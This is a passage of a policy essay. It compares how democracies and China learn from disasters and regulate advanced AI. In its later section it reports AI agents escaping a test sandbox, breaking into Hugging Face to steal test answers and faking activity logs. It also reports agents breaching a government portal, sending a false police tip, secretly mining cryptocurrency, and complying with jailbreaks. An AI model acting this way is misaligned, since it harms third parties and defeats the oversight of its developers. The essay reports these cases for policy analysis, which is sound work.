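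The United States also missed a warning. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open, misleading instruments led operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake without serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send customers clearer instructions, but they did not arrive in time. The plant's owner played down the accident, but state officials were publicly contradicting it by the afternoon of the first day. A presidential commission published its findings seven months later, and by the end of the year the industry had set up an institute to share lessons among plants.

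Japan had more time to act before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The plant was prepared for one of about 6 metres. Managers asked for further study, and the company did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that size arrived. TEPCO took two months to confirm that fuel had melted, and in 2016 it conceded that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. TEPCO had also admitted in 2002 to falsifying inspection records. An inspector had reported the falsification, and the regulator had given the inspector's name to the company.

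Insiders in all three countries had recognized the danger beforehand. The democracies acknowledged sooner that something had gone wrong and held more candid public inquiries, but they did not act on the early warnings any better. Three cases are also too few to calculate accident rates, especially since democracies ran most of the world's reactors.

Reactor design is the better argument that democracies prevent harm. Three Mile Island's strong containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable structure, partly because one would have been expensive. American regulators, whose decisions outsiders could challenge, had insisted on containment. But an autocracy can copy the lessons democracies publish without becoming as open itself. China has built dozens of reactors with containment and has had no publicly known major accident at a power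 plant.

### Leaks from laboratories

In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. People downwind began to die within days, and at least 66 died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, removed hospital records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time, acknowledged the military cause in 1992 as president of Russia. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues then showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory.

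The origin of the 1977 influenza strain is less clear. H1N1 influenza stopped circulating among people in 1957, then reappeared 20 years later, first in China and then in the Soviet Union, almost identical to strains from about 1950. A virus that had kept spreading would have changed far more, so this one almost certainly came from a frozen sample, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. No government has admitted a role.

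Later accidents, in both kinds of regime, came out much faster:

| Accident | What happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, UK, 1978 | A photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory died of the disease; how the virus reached her is disputed | Doctors diagnosed smallpox and officials announced it at once; a government inquiry reported in 1980 |
| Singapore, 2003 | A student caught SARS in a government laboratory | The government invited foreign experts and published their findings within weeks |
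| Taipei, Taiwan, 2003 | A scientist caught SARS while cleaning up a spill, and did not report it immediately | Officials announced the case once tests had confirmed it |
| Beijing, China, 2004 | Two researchers caught SARS; the outbreak reached nine people and killed one | The health ministry announced it about four weeks after the first researcher fell ill, and later punished senior officials |
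| Pirbright, UK, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus reached farms near a research site, probably through leaking drains | Officials pointed to the site within days; investigators reported the next month |
| Dugway, US, 2015 | An army facility had been sending out live anthrax, which it thought was dead, for over a decade | A private company found live spores in its sample and told the authorities |

The three SARS infections happened within eight months, in one democracy and two autocracies, and all three governments disclosed them fairly quickly. China had concealed much of the original SARS outbreak in early 2003, and the resulting damage to its reputation probably encouraged disclosure. The table does not include leaks that governments successfully hid. The Sverdlovsk leak differed mainly in coming from a military laboratory, whose work violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed.

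After SARS, China built a modern network for reporting infectious diseases, as Knutsen and Kolvani describe. But the network depended on its users being able to speak freely, and doctors who tried to raise the alarm about Covid-19 were silenced.

### Dams and a chemical plant

In August 1975, a typhoon brought down the Banqiao dam in central China, along with some 60 others. Estimates of the dead range from 26,000 to well over 150,000, and the higher ones include deaths from later hunger and disease. The hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended 12 sluice gates for the dam, but its builders put in five. The government kept the details largely secret for decades and declassified the death toll only in 2005. Chinese engineers nevertheless used the disaster to revise their flood estimates for other dams.

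India had a comparable failure four years later. The Machchhu dam in Gujarat collapsed in August 1979 and flooded the town of Morbi, killing between 1,800 and 25,000 people. The public knew about it immediately, but the state government appointed an inquiry and then closed it before it reported. Indians may have learned less from this disaster than Chinese engineers did from one they couldn't discuss openly.

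Bhopal is an even harder case for the view that a free press prevents disasters. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide. State authorities put the immediate deaths at 3,787, and other estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. A leak had killed a worker in 1981, and inspectors from the parent company had listed serious hazards in 1982. Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, published several articles predicting a catastrophe. A state minister assured legislators there was no danger. By the night of the leak, the main safety systems were either not working or too small to handle the leak.

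So the information was public, but the officials who could have acted on it had little reason to confront an employer on behalf of the poor people living next to its plant. India passed a broad environmental protection law in 1986. The United States, where nobody had died, passed a law that year requiring companies to tell nearby residents about dangerous chemicals.

### Secrecy in democracies' nuclear programmes

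Democracies look most like autocracies in their military programmes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified files to study accidents with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

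Sagan asked whether good organisations can make dangerous technology almost perfectly safe. Some scholars think they can, through backups, training and learning from mistakes. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think occasional accidents are inevitable in systems with many parts that affect one another quickly. Sagan concluded that the evidence gave more support to Perrow. Backups sometimes caused trouble themselves, as the alarm in Wisconsin did. Officers also often protected their careers by leaving out or playing down what had gone wrong in their reports, so their organisations couldn't learn from it.

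Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting safety problems with American nuclear weapons. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer concluded in 1969 that a single switch had prevented one from exploding. His memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

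Britain and the Soviet Union had serious accidents at military nuclear sites within two weeks of each other in 1957. A waste tank exploded at the Soviet Mayak plant on 29 September, and the government admitted it only in 1989. When a reactor at Windscale in northern England caught fire on 10 October, officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms within days. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report on the causes, which came out 30 years later. The CIA learned of the Soviet accident soon after it happened and also kept it secret.

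These cases suggest that democratic checks work on a military programme mostly after a long delay. Americans eventually got access to the files, which allowed Sagan to write his book. No historian has had similar access to records of Soviet or Chinese nuclear accidents, so counting known accidents would make the United States look worse than it deserves. Governments are now bringing advanced AI into their armed forces, and democratic checks on failures there are likely to be just as slow.

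### What wealth and state capacity explain

Much of the difference between countries has little to do with regime type. In Kahn's data, income is associated with a fivefold difference in disaster deaths. India and China were both poor in the 1970s, and each lost thousands of people to failures of dams that richer countries would probably have built with wider safety margins.

State capacity also mattered in the pandemic. Knutsen and Kolvani measured it mainly by how impartially officials apply the law. Holding other factors constant, they estimated that countries with the most impartial officials had about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than countries with the least impartial. That difference is nearly twice the average excess death rate for either democracies or non-democracies in their data.

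The study also found that the link between democracy and deaths depended on how capable a country's administration was. More democracy went with fewer deaths in countries with at least about the capacity of Mexico or Poland, but may have gone with slightly more where administration was very weak. The study's explanation is that voters and reporters give leaders a reason to save lives and report deaths accurately, but only a capable administration can do either. The pattern held with a different measure of capacity. However, the study compares countries at one point in time, and its data end before China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022.

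The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, both have capable states. If state capacity and democratic checks reinforce each other, the United States should benefit more from its courts and press than a poor democracy would. China's capacity should help it enforce whatever safety rules its leaders want, but help it less in finding out that those rules aren't working.

### Does the record carry over to advanced AI?

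Private companies build advanced AI, and companies also ran the plants at Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Bhopal. In each case, a warning inside the business did not lead to action in time. Regulators, legislators and reporters had to get information out of the company before they could act, and at Fukushima the regulator was too close to the company to press hard for it. A democratic government's openness about its own failures is therefore a weak guide to how soon it will learn of a developer's failures, which depends more on disclosure rules and protection for staff who speak out.

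AI also changes much faster than reactors or dams. A reactor runs for decades, so a lesson from 1979 could still protect people in 2019. The commission on Three Mile Island took only seven months, but a similar inquiry into an AI accident might describe a model that its developer had already replaced. Its lessons about organisations, such as who can order a shutdown, would last longer than those about the model's odd behaviour.

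There are few AI disasters to learn from. Even the older cases are a skewed sample, because people rarely write books about an engineer's warning that led to a repair. Both democracies and autocracies may prevent many accidents that nobody has counted, though autocracies' successes are probably even less well documented.

The hardest problem is harm that nobody can reverse. The usual defence of democracies is that they correct their mistakes, but this assumes that the country survives the first one. In an invented example, a country that learns badly has ten serious AI accidents and a country that learns well has three. If each accident has a one in ten chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible accident is 65% for the first country and 27% for the second. If each has a nine in ten chance, both countries are almost certain to suffer an irreversible accident, with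 a 99.9% chance even for the country that learns well. The value of learning therefore depends on how many accidents a country can survive.

Democracies' record with other dangerous technologies is encouraging for AI systems that approve loans or steer cars, because society can survive nearly every accident they might cause. The record is less reassuring about a permanent loss of control over AI, or an epidemic from a virus that AI helped someone create and that no country could contain.

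Big accidents often follow smaller ones, and democracies may be better at bringing the smaller ones to light, since a country that punishes people for reporting them will miss more of them. The stuck valve in Ohio, for example, was an early warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. But American operators didn't get the lesson from Ohio in time, and neither TEPCO nor the authorities in Bhopal acted on what they knew. Even in democracies, learning from a near miss seems to be much harder than learning from a disaster. AI may make it harder still, because a stuck valve behaves the same way at every plant, whereas an AI system that had learned to hide its behaviour might look safe in every small test.

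Medicine has a better model for preventing harm that can't be undone. In 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, judged the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide, few of them American. East Germany, an autocracy, had also refused to approve it, while several democracies had let it through, so regime type doesn't explain which countries protected their children. Kelsey had the support of a law that required the company to show its drug was safe before selling it, and of superiors who backed her when the company complained.

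## Do democracies regulate advanced AI more strictly than China does?

Democracies do not, in general, regulate advanced AI more strictly than China does. China requires developers to pass a government review before releasing a chatbot to the public, and no democracy does. The European Union has the strictest binding duties aimed at catastrophic risks, while the United States, home to the strongest AI companies, has no comprehensive federal AI law. Much of China's strict regulation controls political speech, which makes abuse by the government more likely. Democracies had a clearer advantage in 2026 in that more serious failures became public there, though often months late and rarely because a law required it.

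The main rules in December 2026 are:

| Rule | Duty before release | Who checks | Largest penalty | Outcomes it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation | Accidents, loss of control, misuse by outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly similar | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million per violation | The same as SB 53 |
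| US federal framework | None on paper; companies may submit models for testing | Federal agencies | None | Misuse by outsiders |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; test the most powerful ones and reduce serious risks | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Accidents, loss of control, misuse by outsiders |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Accidents, loss of control |
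| United Kingdom | None; companies may share models for testing | AI Security Institute | None | Loss of control, misuse by outsiders |
| China's generative AI rules | Pass a security assessment and register any public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Accidents, and control of political content |

### The United States

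Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of bills in Congress to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Without such laws, the US federal government relies on executive orders and agreements with companies.

President Trump's order of June 2026 invites developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release. It explicitly rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder. The final order gives officials 30 days to review a model, while a previous version gave them up to 90. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump had worried about American companies losing their lead over China.

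The system is less voluntary than it sounds. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it, and officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes this criticism in the title of its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

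If that is right, the United States has been stricter with a few frontier models than its written rules suggest. But the White House declined to publish the evaluation framework it went over with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Without it, courts and reporters can't easily judge whether the tests are any good or whether officials treat companies equally.

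The companies also helped shape the nonbinding safety commitments they made to the White House at the end of September, which include independent audits. Duball cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

Binding rules on catastrophic risk in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework each year explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Before deploying a new model, they must also report its abilities, its limits and the results of their risk assessments, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

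SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as an analysis for the California State Assembly put it, but it doesn't require a model to meet any particular safety standard. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law on these grounds and compares it with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 included mandatory audits and could have prohibited some deployments.

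SB 53 covers a company's internal use of its own unreleased models, which many AI rules miss. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

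It is harder to tell whether SB 53 works. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) described the model as the first that OpenAI had put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company not to follow its published framework, but California has apparently not fined anyone for this. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to Mission Local.

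New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and lets a new state office write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws. The three states are testing an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and let officials check the claims.

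The federal government may override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. An override could improve safety if Congress replaced the state laws with stronger federal rules. If Congress replaced them with voluntary commitments, the United States, which has the most capable AI, would have almost no binding rules on catastrophic risk.

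### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Anyone who sells such a model in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk.

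A code of practice details how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give the European AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

No official approves a model before release, but the AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw it. It has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, so there has hardly been time for a case to finish. A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined €300 million, roughly 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

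The EU's amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include many that police, border officials and courts use. The delay weakens some of the EU's protection against abuse by its own governments, although the Act's ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places already applies. The Act exempts military and national security uses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't address government use, and the 2026 dispute over military use of Claude began with a contract.

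### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must also label AI-generated content. The ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, and a fine of 30 million won is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model. The Act's main effect will probably come from the information the ministry collects.

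The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute employs some of the most experienced government testers in the world, but it depends on companies for access, which they can legally refuse.

### China

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to register generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. In practice that covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot. The process works roughly like this:

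1. The company checks its training data and its model against a national standard, which lists 31 risks.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can run its own tests.
3. The national office reviews the application, and the service can open to the public once it is registered.

The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to draw at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. On a separate set of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of the requests it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

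The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and has added many since. It also enforces the rules on a far larger scale than any democracy does. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered ones. It can order a company to suspend a service, and other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, allow fines.

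China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Companies must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users that the content is AI-generated.

The rules for catastrophic risks are much softer. The CAC oversaw version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), which covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a more detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which is also voluntary. It proposes "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model is becoming dangerous, and "red lines" that a model should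 never cross.

Registration doesn't fill the gap, because loss of control is not among the standard's 31 risks. The rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. They target services, so a developer that only publishes a model's parameters for download appears to face much lighter duties. This is a serious omission because Chinese companies publish many of their best models.

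### Strict rules that are also censorship

The first group of risks in the Chinese standard is content that violates "core socialist values". This includes inciting the overthrow of the state and damaging the country's image, as well as content that most governments would want to limit, such as the promotion of terrorism. The same test therefore measures both a model's safety and its compliance with political restrictions.

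The pass mark could be misleading. Suppose one model gives dangerous answers, such as faulty medical advice, to 60 of the 1,000 questions and acceptable answers to the rest. It scores 94% and passes. Another model gives no dangerous answers but discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings frankly in 120 of them. It scores 88% and fails. A regulator might use its discretion to reject the first model anyway, but the score doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

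China would rank as the strictest regulator by number of duties or products taken down, but rankings by safety outcome look quite different. China probably does most to prevent everyday accidents with consumer chatbots, because someone checks the product before the public can use it. The EU comes first on loss of control because it can fine a developer that neglects the danger, while China and the US federal government mostly rely on voluntary guidance.

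Countries are harder to rank on preventing misuse by outsiders. Chatbot providers in China must verify users' identities, usually through a phone number, which helps the police trace both criminals and dissidents. Chinese regulation does more harm than good where abuse by the government itself is concerned, because it requires the country's AI systems to support censorship and lets officials shut down those that don't.

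Censorship might still help with safety indirectly. China now has officials who test models, companies used to waiting for permission, and a way to remove a service quickly. If the government decided to treat AI help with biological weapons as seriously as it treats political dissent, it could add the subject to an existing test. The United States would have to pass a law first. But no one outside the CAC can check how well its testers work, and years of testing for forbidden opinions may not have taught them much about dangerous capabilities.

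A US government test suggests that registration doesn't make models hard to misuse. In September 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot was a registered service, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common method for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre tested DeepSeek's published parameters, without any filters the company may add to its chatbot, and a US agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, but the difference is too wide to dismiss.

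### How companies compare

Companies may do more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: four American companies and Google DeepMind, whose parent is American; Mistral from France; and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China.

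Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research and news reports, plus a survey the institute sent to each company, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows what the scores looked like a year earlier, on a scale from 0 to 4, along with the following edition from December 2025:

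| Company | Country | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | US | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Meta | US | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 | 1.02 |

In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, every company based in a democracy scored above both Chinese ones. But the gap between Anthropic and Meta was 1.58 points, more than twice the gap between Meta and DeepSeek. By December, Z.ai had edged past Meta. The institute's index page for summer 2026 lists Alibaba Cloud above xAI and DeepSeek above Mistral, presumably in order of score like the earlier scorecards. If so, the lowest-scoring company is based in the country with the heaviest binding duties on catastrophic risk.

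The index measures how much companies disclose about safety as well as how safe they are. A company would score badly if it carefully followed a safety plan but kept it secret, and could score well with an impressive published plan that it neglected, as long as nobody noticed. Openness doesn't divide neatly between democracies and autocracies either, since Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the 2026 survey, while Z.ai did. The institute warned in 2025 that some of its indicators, such as self-governance and information sharing, matter less in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves because the government already regulates them.

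Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) tracks laws, technical papers, expert opinion and company practice that an American index is likely to miss, using mostly Chinese-language sources. It found that Chinese research on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year, but that few leading developers published results of tests for frontier risks. Concordia also tests Chinese, American and European models itself, using public benchmarks for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. These tests assess every developer in the same way, which the Safety Index can't do, although a benchmark can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

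Concordia also has limits as a source. It helped write the framework that it hopes Chinese developers will adopt, and a Beijing organisation that depends on access to officials and companies has good reason to be tactful about both. It can also count papers and policies more easily than tests that a company cancelled or warnings that a manager ignored.

### Do open societies find out?

In 2026 AI companies provided an unusually good test of the claim that democracies expose failures.

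During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's researchers turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity and confined a group of AI agents to a sandbox with no internet access. The agents found an unknown flaw in the software, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known cyberattack by autonomous systems that were not yet public. About 700 agents took part, and some faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

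Several other cases came out afterwards:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Who brought it out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | By mid-July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days after the break-in, but two months after OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May |
| Agents hijack a German website | May | Early September | Reuters, which tied the agents to OpenAI | Four months |
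| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | September | OpenAI | Three months before the government knew |
| Claude sends a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police | July | The police learned in September; public report on 9 October | Anthropic | Two months to the police, three to the public |
| Other cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving | Mostly May and June | By 16 October, when the total reached 19 | OpenAI | Up to five months |

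Information Age reported the Australian case in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the incident's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". Anthropic described the Philadelphia case, in which the false tip was marked as spam, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also described other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

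These dates suggest that harm becomes public fastest when the victim notices it. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. The German, Australian and American organisations had less chance of noticing, or of knowing whose software was responsible, and the public did not learn of those incidents for months.

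The laws that should have forced disclosure contributed very little. California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena explain why. The California, New York and Illinois laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories, and three of them require actual harm such as injury or death. The remaining category has three conditions that must all hold:

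- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

OpenAI's agents arguably met the first two conditions, since nobody had designed the test to make them attack a real company. The last condition is much harder to prove for an attack that injured nobody and did little financial damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until they have the information a report would contain.

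Even a mandatory report might not have reached the public. SB 53 reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

OpenAI also controlled much of what outsiders could learn. It let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. OpenAI later fired three safety employees, including one who had been its contact with those groups, for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. The company said the three had broken its rules, which may be true, but other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell investigators.

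Democratic institutions reacted quickly once the news was out. California's legislature held a hearing on 10 August. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation that month and demanded documents at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, less than four months after OpenAI's admission. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also called the company a public nuisance, a legal idea that long predates SB 53 (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

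Public attention also seems to have encouraged more honesty, since a company that expects reporters, legislators and victims to find out eventually has a reason to speak first. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed the stricter SB 1047. By 30 September it had sent notices to 100 organisations its models might have affected.

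Chinese developers also publish disclosures, but fewer and less detailed ones. The best comparison is a technical report that a team linked to Alibaba published at the end of 2025 about an AI agent called ROME. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. A security system at Alibaba Cloud flagged the activity. The team described the episode in a short passage that didn't give a date or say whether it had told any regulator. DeepSeek also included safety tests in the material it published in *Nature* in 2025 about its R1 model. No Chinese developer appears to have published a list of incidents comparable to OpenAI's 19.

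Chinese companies may be silent about incidents because they hide them, fail to notice them, or have fewer of them. OpenAI has far more computing power than a typical Chinese developer and can run many more agents at once. If incidents rise in proportion to computing power, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's would have had about two by the time OpenAI had 19. Reporting no incidents is much weaker evidence of concealment when about two are expected than when 19 are.

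Chinese officials may know more about serious cybersecurity incidents than the public does. Since November 2025, companies in China have had to report such incidents on their networks to the authorities, usually within four hours, compared with 15 days in California. The rule would probably cover the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the damage were large enough. But the reports go to the CAC, and the public learns of an incident only if the government or the company discloses it. China's rules on software flaws also restrict what researchers can publish before a fix is available.

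Foreigners sometimes expose failures at Chinese AI companies. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz alerted the company. Foreigners can do this for products they can reach, but they would not be able to detect an accident inside a Chinese company's private test. OpenAI's agents began their attack in a private test at OpenAI.

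## What happens to the argument when democratic checks weaken?

The argument that democracies should lead in AI depends on working checks, and several American checks weakened in 2025. Congress weakened most, while courts and elections held up better. American institutions still limit their government far more than Chinese institutions do, but a US lead now offers less protection than it did a few years ago. AI could also make lost checks harder to restore.

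### How far the ratings have fallen

V-Dem lowered the United States' score on its Liberal Democracy Index from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall in any country that year. Of the 25,464 yearly scores V-Dem has for countries since 1789, only 36 fell further from the year before. The largest drop, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the United States in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 score.

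Nord and colleagues compare the speed of the US decline with declines in other countries. Viktor Orbán took over four years to bring about a drop of that size in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about ten in India. Nord and colleagues rate American democracy as back at its 1965 level, when its main fault was that many Black Americans couldn't vote. In 2025 the main fault was that other institutions did little to restrain the president.

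Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives a milder verdict. Freedom House, an American non-profit that scores political rights and civil liberties, lowered the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100 but still classes it as "Free". It took off one point each for Congress's loss of control over policy, weaker safeguards against corruption and reprisals against political speech. The two projects' assessments are probably closer than their scores. Freedom House awards each of its 25 questions a whole number of points from 0 to 4, so a problem either lowers the score by a full point or leaves it unchanged, while V-Dem's scale can register smaller changes on dozens of indicators at once.

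Some critics suspect that American academics, who lean left as a group, exaggerate the decline. Tests of V-Dem's ratings can't rule out a small bias, but a bias that small couldn't produce a fall of 0.18.

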